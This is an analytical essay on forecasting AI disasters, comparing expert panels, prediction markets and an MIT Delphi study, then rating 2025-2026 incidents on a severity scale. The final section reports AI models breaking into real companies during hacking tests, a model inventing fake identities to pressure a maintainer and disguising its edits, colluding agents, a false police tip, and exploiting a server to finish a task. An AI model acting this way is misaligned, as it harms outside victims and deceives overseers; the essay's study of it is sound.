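The chance of a harm event and the chance of a catastrophe are two points on one curve. Let N(x) be the expected number of events by 2050 that kill at least x people. The simplest curve is one on which every tenfold rise in deaths reduces N by the same factor. Then N(x) is proportional to x⁻ˢ, where s is the tail slope:

s = log₁₀(N₁/N₂) / log₁₀(x₂/x₁).

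If events are independent, a 62% probability converts to 0.97 expected events and a 2% probability to 0.020, so harm events are 48 times as common as catastrophes. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, which is 16 million times 50. The slope is therefore log₁₀(48) / log₁₀(16 million) = 1.68 / 7.2 = 0.23. The next table compares this with the slopes for slow and rapid progress.

| Assumption about AI progress | Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | Expected number | Tail slope | A tenfold rise in deaths makes events rarer by a factor of |
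|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 0.010 | 0.27 | 1.9 |
| None | 2% | 0.020 | 0.23 | 1.7 |
| Rapid | 5% | 0.051 | 0.18 | 1.5 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison because, like the 62%, it doesn't assume slow or rapid progress. Under rapid progress, smaller disasters would presumably also be more likely, so the true slope is probably steeper than 0.18. By the same reasoning, the true slope under slow progress is probably shallower than 0.27.

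All three slopes are very shallow, even compared with the slope for wars, which are notorious for their extreme range of sizes. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) cites exponents of 1.5 to 1.7 for the deaths in whole wars. These exponents describe how common wars of a particular size are. The tail slope describes how common wars of at least that size are, and it is lower by 1, at 0.5 to 0.7. At that slope, a tenfold rise in deaths makes wars three to five times rarer. Other kinds of disasters are similar. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) puts the exponent for all disasters together, from earthquakes and epidemics to transport accidents, at 1.48, for a tail slope of 0.48.

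Small differences in slope have a large effect over seven tenfold steps. If the experts are right about harm events but AI disasters have a slope of 0.5, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would be 0.024%. With a slope of 0.7, it would be below 0.001%. The experts' 2% is about 85 times the first figure and over 2,000 times the second.

Any slope below 1 also means that the largest disasters account for most of the expected deaths. With the experts' slope of 0.23, disasters ten times as deadly are only 1.7 times as rare, so each tenfold step up contributes about six times as many expected deaths as the one before. If this continued forever, the average death toll would be infinite. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb noted that war casualties appear to have an infinite average but can't, because a war can't kill more people than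 there are. AI disasters have the same limit, and the catastrophe question is already close to it.

### One kind of danger or two?

Taken literally, the experts' slope implies that nearly 60% of AI disasters that kill at least 50 people would kill at least 500. That is hard to believe of plane crashes and blackouts, most of which would kill far fewer than 500.

A more natural explanation is that experts have two kinds of danger in mind. The first is accidents and attacks that get rarer with size at about the same rate as other disasters. The second is a catastrophe that happens without intermediate-sized disasters along the way, perhaps caused by AI systems far more capable than today's. Kokotajlo's AI that waits until it can win would be an example. If the first kind has a slope of 0.5, it contributes only 0.024% to the chance of a catastrophe, so nearly all of the 2% must come from the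 second.

How much warning shots can show about catastrophe risk depends on which of the two explanations is right. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) likes the institute's new dashboard partly because it includes smaller losses, which people can observe and which "might well tell us something about larger risks". If one process produces disasters of every size, they would, and ten years without a harm event would be a good reason to lower the estimate for catastrophes as well. But if most of the catastrophe risk comes from a separate route, those ten years would be little reason to lower that estimate.

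A question about an intermediate disaster would help show which explanation is right. A straight line between the experts' two answers implies a 9% chance that an AI disaster kills at least a million people by 2050. If accidents instead follow a slope of 0.5 and there is a separate 2% route to catastrophe, the chance is about 3%. The closest existing forecast falls between the two. Superforecasters in the conditional-trees study gave a 6% chance to a million unintended deaths followed by an ineffective response, but there were only eight of them and they used a different counting rule.

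The slope is also only as reliable as the two answers used to calculate it. The 62% includes events that reach $100 billion without killing 50 people, so the chance of 50 deaths alone must be lower. If half of the expected events qualified only because of the money, the slope would fall from 0.23 to 0.19. LEAP's harm question is also about a single event, while its catastrophe question adds up deaths over five years. This difference can matter a great deal. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* finds exponents of about 2.5 for individual events within a war, which correspond to a tail slope of 1.5, much steeper than for whole wars. A catastrophe made up of many linked events could therefore be much likelier than a single event with the same number of deaths.

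The 2% is the weaker of the two answers. AI catastrophes have left no record, and even for wars, which have left a long one, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) notes that uncertainty tends to be greatest for the largest and rarest cases. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who advises LEAP and thinks highly of it, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that probabilities of existential risk from AI don't come from any validated model. Much of their argument seems to apply to the killing of a tenth of humanity, though that is not quite an existential risk.

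People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which they answer. Bouchard describes a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they gave odds of "1 in X", and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. LEAP's panelists know much more about forecasting than most people, and one of its researchers said that the team was testing for such effects. But if the 2% were too high by only a factor of ten, the slope would rise from 0.23 to 0.37, over halfway to the 0.48 for all disasters.

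### A market at 71%

The experts' 16% by 2031 looks low beside Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, where the price in July 2025 implied a 71% chance by the end of 2030. The market covers a single incident that causes $1 billion in damage. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths are also enough.

The market had only about 70 traders, and its prices for different years were a little erratic. In July they implied a 55% chance of a qualifying incident by the end of 2029 and 71% by 2030, so 2030 alone accounted for 16 percentage points, compared with two for 2029. By the end of October 2025, Manifold's prices were smoother, at 25% by the end of 2026, 62% by 2029 and still 71% by 2030. The price for 2025 had fallen from 15% to 8% as the year went on without a qualifying incident.

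The gap between LEAP and Manifold is larger in expected events than in percentages. Over periods of about five and a half years each, Manifold's 71% corresponds to 1.24 expected events and the LEAP experts' 16% to 0.17, about a seventh as many.

Manifold's lower threshold for financial damage could in principle explain all of this. LEAP's threshold for deaths is lower than Manifold's, at 50 rather than 100, but its threshold for damage is 100 times as high. If most incidents qualified because of their cost, a tail slope of 0.43 for costs would make LEAP's events seven times rarer. That slope is steeper than the one between LEAP's own two answers but slightly shallower than the slopes for deaths in wars and disasters, so this explanation is plausible.

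Two Metaculus questions suggest that forecasts depend on more than the thresholds. Both concern an event caused by an AI malfunction before 2032, with damage measured in 2021 dollars. The first, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, has a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and its 135 forecasters put the chance at 75% in January 2025. The second has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, and 36 forecasters put the chance at 25% in December 2024. By October 2025, the forecasts had risen to 80% and 40%.

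| Forecast | Deaths | Damage | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | 50 | $100 billion | By 2031 | About 16% |
| Manifold, October 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | By 2030 | 71% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus (harder version), October 2025 | 1,000 | $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% |

Metaculus forecasters expect 0.51 events that meet the stricter threshold, about a third of the 1.61 they expect to meet the looser one. If deaths determine which events qualify, this implies a tail slope of 0.50, similar to that of wars and other disasters. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the forecast by a sensible amount.

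But any event that meets the thresholds in the harder Metaculus question also meets LEAP's, since 1,000 deaths is more than 50 and $200 billion is more than $100 billion. Metaculus forecasters still gave the harder question a 40% chance, while LEAP's experts gave their easier one about 16%, so the thresholds can't explain the gap. Multiplying medians might account for some of it, and the harder Metaculus question had only about 40 forecasters. The rest must come either from a real disagreement about the next few years or from different ideas about when AI is responsible for a disaster.

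Manifold's rules show how much room there is to disagree about which incidents count. The incident has to be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output, and it must have been impossible without AI. Ordinary software bugs and simple models such as speech recognition don't count. An attack counts if an AI planned it after a person told it to cause a disaster, but not if the AI only helped a terrorist with research. A strike by an AI-led weapon counts only if its operators didn't intend it. Several of these conditions look stricter than the LEAP panelists' idea of an AI-driven event, since they included AI-assisted military systems and deliberate weaponization among the likely causes. Stricter conditions should lower Manifold's price relative to LEAP's forecast, which makes the gap harder to explain.

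Other parts of Manifold's rules are looser. The market's creator, who decides the outcome, gives examples of incidents that would qualify. One is a cyberattack by AI that causes "a significant outage of a widely used service (like Gmail)", which might not cost $1 billion. Another is a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves, although the rules also exclude the combined damage from separate incidents. A trader who expects generous judging therefore has reason to bet on a higher probability than the written threshold justifies.

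Other Manifold prices also seem to depend on who or what is blamed for the harm. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires only more than $100 million in damage, but the damage must be directly attributable to an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions, evades oversight or behaves autonomously in harmful ways. In May 2026 the price for such an incident in 2026 was 25%, the same as the October 2025 price for a $1 billion incident by the end of 2026. The prices matched despite the much lower damage threshold, though less of the year was left by May.

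Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* resolves YES if an official report or a credible article in a major news outlet blames AI. Its price was 73% in February 2026. LEAP's experts gave only about 31% to an event by 2035 that might kill as few as 50 people. The market has just six traders, so it is weak evidence of what anyone believes, but a news article that blames AI for a thousand deaths is much easier to come by than proof that the deaths wouldn't have happened without AI.

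## The MIT Delphi study: spreading 100 points over five levels of harm

LEAP and the prediction markets cover only one or two thresholds at a time, so readers have to guess the rest of the severity curve from a few points. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked for the whole curve at once, much as Kokotajlo had suggested to Shah. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, their 272 experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, more than the roughly 16% that LEAP's experts implied for a much smaller disaster by 2031. Much of that difference probably comes from how the two studies counted harm.

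### Three rounds of ratings

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who else is on the panel, and between rounds they see what the others said. Saeri and colleagues ran the first round in September 2025. In October and November, they showed participants histograms of the group's answers and the written reasons for them, then let participants revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Repeating the questions is meant to resolve disagreements caused by misread definitions, but it may also draw people toward the middle of the histogram even when the middle is wrong.

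The 24 risks come from an earlier MIT taxonomy and range from toxic content to misalignment. A few, such as competition between AI developers, are more causes of accidents than accidents. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

MIT FutureTech led the study with the University of Queensland. Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over the next five years, assuming business as usual, with no additional safeguards specific to AI. They then repeated the estimates assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organizations. The researchers deliberately kept this description short and accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

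The levels cover ten kinds of harm, four of which are in the table.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local outage | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services | Systematic voter suppression |
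| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other six are property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, discrimination, violations of rights, and loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level any of them reached.

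The scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion. Catastrophic losses originally started at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey thought this was too low, partly because some risks already do more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the top of the severe level where it was.

The severe level is also very wide. It runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, so it includes both a bad train crash and a war. The 2023 study's warning-shot question used a threshold of 10,000 deaths, which falls in the middle of that range.

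### From points to exceedance probabilities

Because the points add up to 100, they are best read as a highest-level distribution, and adding them from the top level down gives exceedance probabilities. In a written explanation that Saeri and colleagues reproduce, one panelist described dividing their points for unfair discrimination by AI. Under business as usual, the panelist gave 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe harm. With pragmatic mitigations, the panelist gave them 60 and 20, and didn't specify the other 20, which presumably went to the two lowest levels.

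| Level | Points, business as usual | Chance of this level or worse | Points, with mitigations | Chance of this level or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or minor | 0 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| Substantial | 70 | 100% | 60 | 80% |
| Severe | 30 | 30% | 20 | 20% |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

This panelist was certain that biased AI would do at least substantial harm by 2030 if nothing changed, and thought mitigations would cut the chance of severe harm by a third.

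For the panel as a whole, the main summary is an average severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with an invented risk that has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each by its probability gives 2.55. The same number comes from adding 1 to the exceedance probabilities of the upper four levels: 1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05. If Eₖ is the chance of level k or worse, then

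average severity = 1 + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅.

We can use this to work out roughly what the panel thought about the middle levels. The panel gave the highest chance of catastrophe to "dangerous capabilities", which covers mass harm from AI systems that can do things like deceive people, develop weapons or spread themselves. Its average severity was 3.49 and its chance of catastrophe was 21.5%, so E₂, E₃ and E₄ must add up to 2.275. None of them can be more than 1, and each can be no larger than the one before it. E₄, the chance of severe harm or worse, is therefore between 28% (if E₂ and E₃ are both 1) and 76% (if all three are equal).

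With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues report that average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 for every risk. These figures are enough to calculate a looser set of limits.

| Dangerous capabilities, by 2030 | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or worse | At least 76% | At least 61% |
| Substantial or worse | At least 64% | At least 42% |
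| Severe or worse | 28% to 76% | 12% to 67% |
| Catastrophic | 21.5% | 12% |

So the panel thought harm on the scale of dozens of deaths or millions of dollars was more likely than not under business as usual. The two summary figures give much less information about the severe level, where most forecasters would put a serious warning shot.

Average severity is also a strange way to rank risks. Moving ten points from negligible to minor raises the average by 0.1, the same as moving ten points from severe to catastrophic, though the second change could mean millions more deaths. False information ranks among the five most severe risks by this measure and misalignment doesn't, even though misalignment had the higher chance of catastrophe, at about 17% compared with 12.8%.

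### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

The next table gives the average chance of catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Misalignment is the closest of these to what Shah and Kokotajlo were arguing about. One panelist doubted that a single superintelligent AI would be the main danger in the next five years. They instead expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement, to cause a lot of smaller failures, so they put fewer points at the extremes. Their forecast is close to the future of embezzling AI employees that Christiano described in 2020.

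Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into a total chance of catastrophe, because the risks are probably correlated and they never asked panelists about the total. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the categories overlap. A bioweapon designed with AI would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a panelist who thought competition had led a developer to release the AI too early could count it under competition as well. If every panelist had the same few disasters in mind for all 24 risks, the total could be little more than 21.5%, which is the lowest it can be.

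### A higher probability for a bigger disaster

LEAP's 16% is for an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The MIT study's catastrophic level has the same financial threshold, but its death threshold is one million, 20,000 times as high. If only deaths and money mattered, any single event that met the MIT threshold would also meet LEAP's, so the MIT figure should be lower. Even if the risk falls with the death toll only very slowly, as LEAP's answers imply, an event with a million deaths would have only about a 2% chance by 2031.

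Some of the gap comes from the scenarios. LEAP's panelists could take future safeguards into account, whereas the 21.5% is for a scenario with no new ones. Someone who thought pragmatic mitigations were as likely as not would average 21.5% and 12% to get about 17%. That is almost the same as LEAP's figure, but still for a far deadlier disaster.

A second reason is that deaths and money are only two of the ten kinds of harm. Experts had to use the highest level that any kind reached, so each extra kind adds another way to reach the top level. If each of the ten had an independent 2% chance of being catastrophic, the chance that at least one would be is 18%. This probably matters most for risks like false information, which covers AI that spreads falsehoods by accident. That seems unlikely to kill a million people by 2030, but "global breakdown of truth and trust" also counts as catastrophic,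 and some panelists thought something like it had already begun.

The thresholds for different kinds of harm also aren't equally demanding. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths, which would make it much worse than the catastrophic level requires. But an AI fault that cut off power in two neighboring countries for an afternoon would fit the infrastructure example, though hardly anyone would consider it as bad as a million deaths.

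### Does harm have to come from a single event?

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event". The question the MIT experts answered is about harm from a risk over five years and doesn't mention an event, so a person could reasonably consider either a single event or everything the risk causes in that time. LEAP's harm question is about a single event.

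At least one panelist was clearly adding up harm. They commented that cyberattacks involving AI already did far more damage than the "$20b per year catastrophic" level. The scale has no yearly threshold, so they had apparently divided $100 billion by five. Similar comments appear under scams and false information, but the comments are anonymous and could all be by the same person.

A small group of people like this could produce the panel's average. Suppose some of the 84 experts on cyberattacks and weapons thought catastrophic harm was certain because the total was already on course to exceed $100 billion, and everyone else put the probability at 5%. The average would be 21% if only about 14 of the 84, or one in six, were in the first group. Nobody knows how many experts reasoned this way, but the average could mostly reflect a difference in how people read the question.

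Another panelist thought the question about inequality and unemployment was "severely flawed" for a related reason. If 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 a year spend a year out of work because of AI, they lose $10 million in total, which counts as substantial harm. If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 a year lose a year's pay, the total is $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic. The panelist pointed out that both could happen in a future where AI makes society much better off overall.

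One objection is that small losses spread over many people can add up to a catastrophe that no one would notice as an event. Another is that the scale counts losses without subtracting gains. A panelist who rated unequal performance across groups raised this second problem with formulas for estimating kidney function. Some of these formulas work less well for certain patients, who then miss out on transplants, and dozens or hundreds may die each year as a result. Whether this counts as harm from the formula depends on what would have happened without it, and the same patients might not have been able to get a better test.

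The lack of a rule about causes affects deaths as well as money. One panelist thought dangerous capabilities had already done severe harm, because AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 extra casualties in the war in Ukraine. The 2023 study had specifically excluded drone attacks in Ukraine from its question about escalating warning shots.

Accumulated harm is worth forecasting, but it is a poor guide to warning shots, because people have to be able to see a warning shot and react to it. A hundred billion dollars in lost wages, spread over five years and a million households, may never become one. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates individual incidents on a related scale. According to its description, this leaves out harms such as labor displacement, which build up over many events.

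The ambiguity also weakens one of the study's policy conclusions. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable" and require action. The paper bases this partly on US guidelines for dam safety. A dam failure is one sudden event with no benefits to set against it. If some of the 10% is for gradual losses in a growing economy, the two risks aren't comparable, though a 10% chance of a million deaths certainly would be comparable.

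### Averages, experts and volunteers

LEAP's figures are medians and the MIT study's are means, which a few very high answers can pull up. The MIT study's 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. If all 120 panelists with expertise in dangerous capabilities rated it, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. When answers can't go below zero and the standard deviation exceeds the mean, there are usually many low answers and a few very high ones. For example, if four-fifths of a panel said 8% and one-fifth said about 75%, the mean and spread would be roughly the same as these, but the median would be 8%, half of LEAP's figure. Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts disagreed most about how many points to give to catastrophe.

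They also point out that their panelists are specialists in AI risk, with no record of accurate forecasting, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 21.5%, but it explains little of the gap with LEAP, because LEAP's 16% also comes from experts and its superforecasters gave a slightly higher figure.

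Self-selection may matter more. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them, or 20%, completed the survey. Others signed up through a public form or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI are presumably more willing to spend three rounds thinking about how it could go wrong. If those who took part averaged 21.5% and the other four-fifths of those invited would have averaged 8%, the figure for everyone would have been about 11%. (The 8% is invented.)

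Panelists also rated only the risks they specialized in, and people tend to specialize in what worries them. As a partial check on this, the study asked all panelists to pick their three biggest concerns from the full list. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, chosen by 27%, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 22%, so specialists are evidently not the only ones who worry about these two. But concern doesn't always match rated severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among concerns and 20th by severity.

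The MIT panel may have been about right and LEAP's experts too low. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten, and cite the harder Metaculus question about AI malfunctions. The forecast on that question was 40%, well above either panel's, but the question requires only 1,000 deaths. A factor of ten is also a generous margin, since it would allow anything from about 2% to 100%.

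### The pull of the empty box

People who divide probability among a list of options tend toward an equal split, a bias psychologists call partition dependence. With five levels of harm, an equal split puts 20% on each, including "catastrophic". If a panelist believes the chance of catastrophe is 5%, but the bias moves their answer a third of the way to 20%, they will write down 10%, the level used in the study's headline.

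Even with mitigations, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks, including toxic content and the difficulty of explaining how an AI makes decisions. One panelist thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe but still kept "a small tail risk". Another wondered how much cognitive bias was involved in moving answers by round numbers such as 5 or 10 percentage points.

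Many panelists, however, left some levels empty. The panelist who rated discrimination put points on only two of the five levels under business as usual. Several gave few or no points to the lowest levels because AI had already done more harm than that. One mentioned lawyers who had filed court briefs with citations invented by AI, which could easily cost $10,000 in a single case.

Ruling out the lowest levels can make the bias at the top worse, though. With all five levels available, a drift toward an equal split can raise a low estimate to at most 20%. If existing harm has already ruled out "negligible" and "minor", an equal split among the remaining three levels is 33% each. The panelist who believes in a 5% chance of catastrophe and drifts a third of the way would then write down about 14%. The objection about job losses therefore affects the higher levels too, because panelists move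 points up from levels that AI has already passed.

Researchers could test for this by giving half of a panel a scale that splits the severe level in two at 10,000 deaths. The definition of a catastrophe would stay the same, so its probability should too. If that half gave a lower probability, the format would account for part of the original figure. The extra level would also distinguish a disaster that kills 200 people from one that kills 900,000, a difference that matters to forecasters of warning shots.

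## Placing the incidents of 2025 and 2026 on a severity scale

When Shah wrote down his five levels, he had real examples only for the lowest. By late 2026, AI models had broken into companies, invented people to deceive a programmer, and sent a false tip to the police. We can use these cases to check whether his levels can sort real events and how far up the scale AI incidents have reached. None comes close to the 50 deaths or $100 billion in LEAP's harm question, so they are little help in checking the top of the scale.

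### Break-ins during tests

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic started searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic added a fourth case in September.

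All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access. In fact it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that built the exercises. The results were:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, it took credentials and user data and deleted records.
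- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. All of them apparently belonged to security firms that check new packages. One firm's machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realized the company was real.
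- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task.

Other developers had similar cases. Meta's Muse Spark model broke into another company during a test and reportedly changed that company's internal system, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) describes an OpenAI incident, separate from the one at Hugging Face, in which a model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Irregular was involved in both this incident and Meta's, and it traced Meta's break-in to the same fault as Anthropic's.

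In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September, the company had decided that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now saw two kinds of misalignment in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

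The evidence for the change is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so only three times, or about 1% of the time. Anthropic then edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that the internet might be real, but its behavior hardly changed. It stopped trying to publish the package by the original route when the record included a line saying explicitly that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of trials, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

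In Anthropic's first account, Claude was mistakenly directed at the wrong target. In the second, Claude also saw signs that the target was real and continued anyway. Opus 4.7 went further in one respect: it recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. The research model seems to have behaved best, since it stopped on its own, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran parts of the incident.

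### A deception that people caught

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but that finding doesn't cover everything its models did that summer. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions.

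In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered switching to a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

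This is close to one of the warnings Shah listed, a misaligned but incompetent AI whose deceptive plan people catch. But the model doesn't seem to have been hiding a goal of its own, as a model would in Hubinger's deceptive alignment. AISI thinks it lied to finish its assigned exercise, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed.

Hubinger also expected similar AI systems to cooperate easily, and there was a little such cooperation. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. But the agents didn't show the patience that Hubinger and Kokotajlo worried about. They cooperated in public, on a task they could have abandoned without losing anything, and the network traffic from one of them set off an alarm.

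### A false tip and two hacking campaigns

Some of the other incidents did much less harm. In July an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and concerned an unsolved murder. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the model filled in the page's tip form as someone who might have information. The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

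Claude had claimed to remember a person matching "the description", although the page didn't describe a suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic interprets this as Claude making up example content, not trying to deceive anyone. Claude's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in but didn't cover submitting forms.

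The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which rates them all as significantly less severe than the break-ins. In another, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculations. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that the behavior in the break-ins was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The university case is much milder, but it suggests that a model can break into a system just to finish its task.

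People, not AI models, started the last two incidents. In one, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), hackers used Claude to carry out most of a spying operation with little human involvement. In the other, attackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, exposing large amounts of private data.

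### Which of Shah's levels has AI reached?

The table classifies the incidents and gives a tentative level for each.

| Incident | Harm | Misalignment or misuse | Concealment by the AI | Setting | Shah's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Data taken, records deleted, a security firm's database entered | Misalignment | None found | Test, but real victims | Moderate (disputed) |
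| Meta's break-in | Reported changes to a company's system | Unclear | None reported | Test, but a real victim | Moderate (disputed) |
| Attempt to plant malicious code during AISI's test | None found | Misalignment | Yes | Test, but real targets | Moderate (disputed) |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Loss of trust | Misalignment | None evident | Test, but a real website | Minor, some damage |
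| Spying operation disclosed in November 2025 | Espionage | Misuse | Not the issue | Real use | Moderate, if misuse counts |
| Breach of Mexican agencies | Large amounts of private data exposed | Misuse | Not the issue | Real use | Moderate, if misuse counts |

All four test cases in the table pose the same problem for Hubinger's definition as the Hugging Face break-in did, because in each one a model being tested affected people or organizations outside the test.

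The break-ins are the hardest incidents to place. Shah's moderate level covers acts comparable to those the law punishes, and a person who broke into a company and deleted its records could expect to be prosecuted. But the embezzling AI and the Ponzi-scheme AI in his examples know they are acting against people's wishes, whereas Claude had instructions to break into something, thought (or at least wrote) that the target was part of the exercise, and didn't try to hide what it did. "Moderate" still seems the better fit. The law often punishes recklessness as well as intent, and Shah's third example at this level, an AI that helps minors find shops selling alcohol, is hardly worse than deleting a company's records.

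The attempt during AISI's test is also hard to place. It did no known harm, which would make it a minor failure. But the law punishes attempted crimes too, and inventing people to win a stranger's trust is much closer to running a Ponzi scheme than anything in the break-ins. Shah's embezzler combines damage with concealment. Anthropic's four cases involved no concealment and AISI's did no known damage, so a forecaster who requires both could reasonably hold that none of these incidents reaches the moderate level.

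The legal test gives some odd results if applied strictly. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that knowingly giving police a false report is a misdemeanor in Pennsylvania, though the law refers to "a person". If that offense were enough to meet the test, a tip that went straight to a spam folder would be on the same level as the theft of a company's data. The main damage was to trust, and Philadelphia's police called it unacceptable that they didn't hear about the tip for two months. The incident fits Shah's second level almost exactly, since most of the damage at that level is bad publicity or lost trust.

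Shah's scale is mainly about AI systems doing things that people don't want, which is a reason to leave out misuse such as the two hacking campaigns, where the AI did what the hackers wanted. But the AI in his alcohol example presumably did what its users wanted too. Someone who counts misuse would say that AI reached the moderate level by November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed the spying operation, while someone who excludes it would point to the break-ins of 2026.

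On most readings, AI has reached the lowest three levels of the scale. Shah gave the moderate level a 90% probability, assuming that capable AI systems would be in wide use with the problem still unsolved, which is arguably the case now. His forecast looks correct if failures in tests count, and he always said they should.

The fourth level requires both huge news coverage and a lot of damage. The Hugging Face break-in got plenty of coverage, but none of these incidents did that much damage. None resembled a failed takeover either. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, and the agents in AISI's test never tried to escape the isolated machines they were running on.

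### Adding persistence

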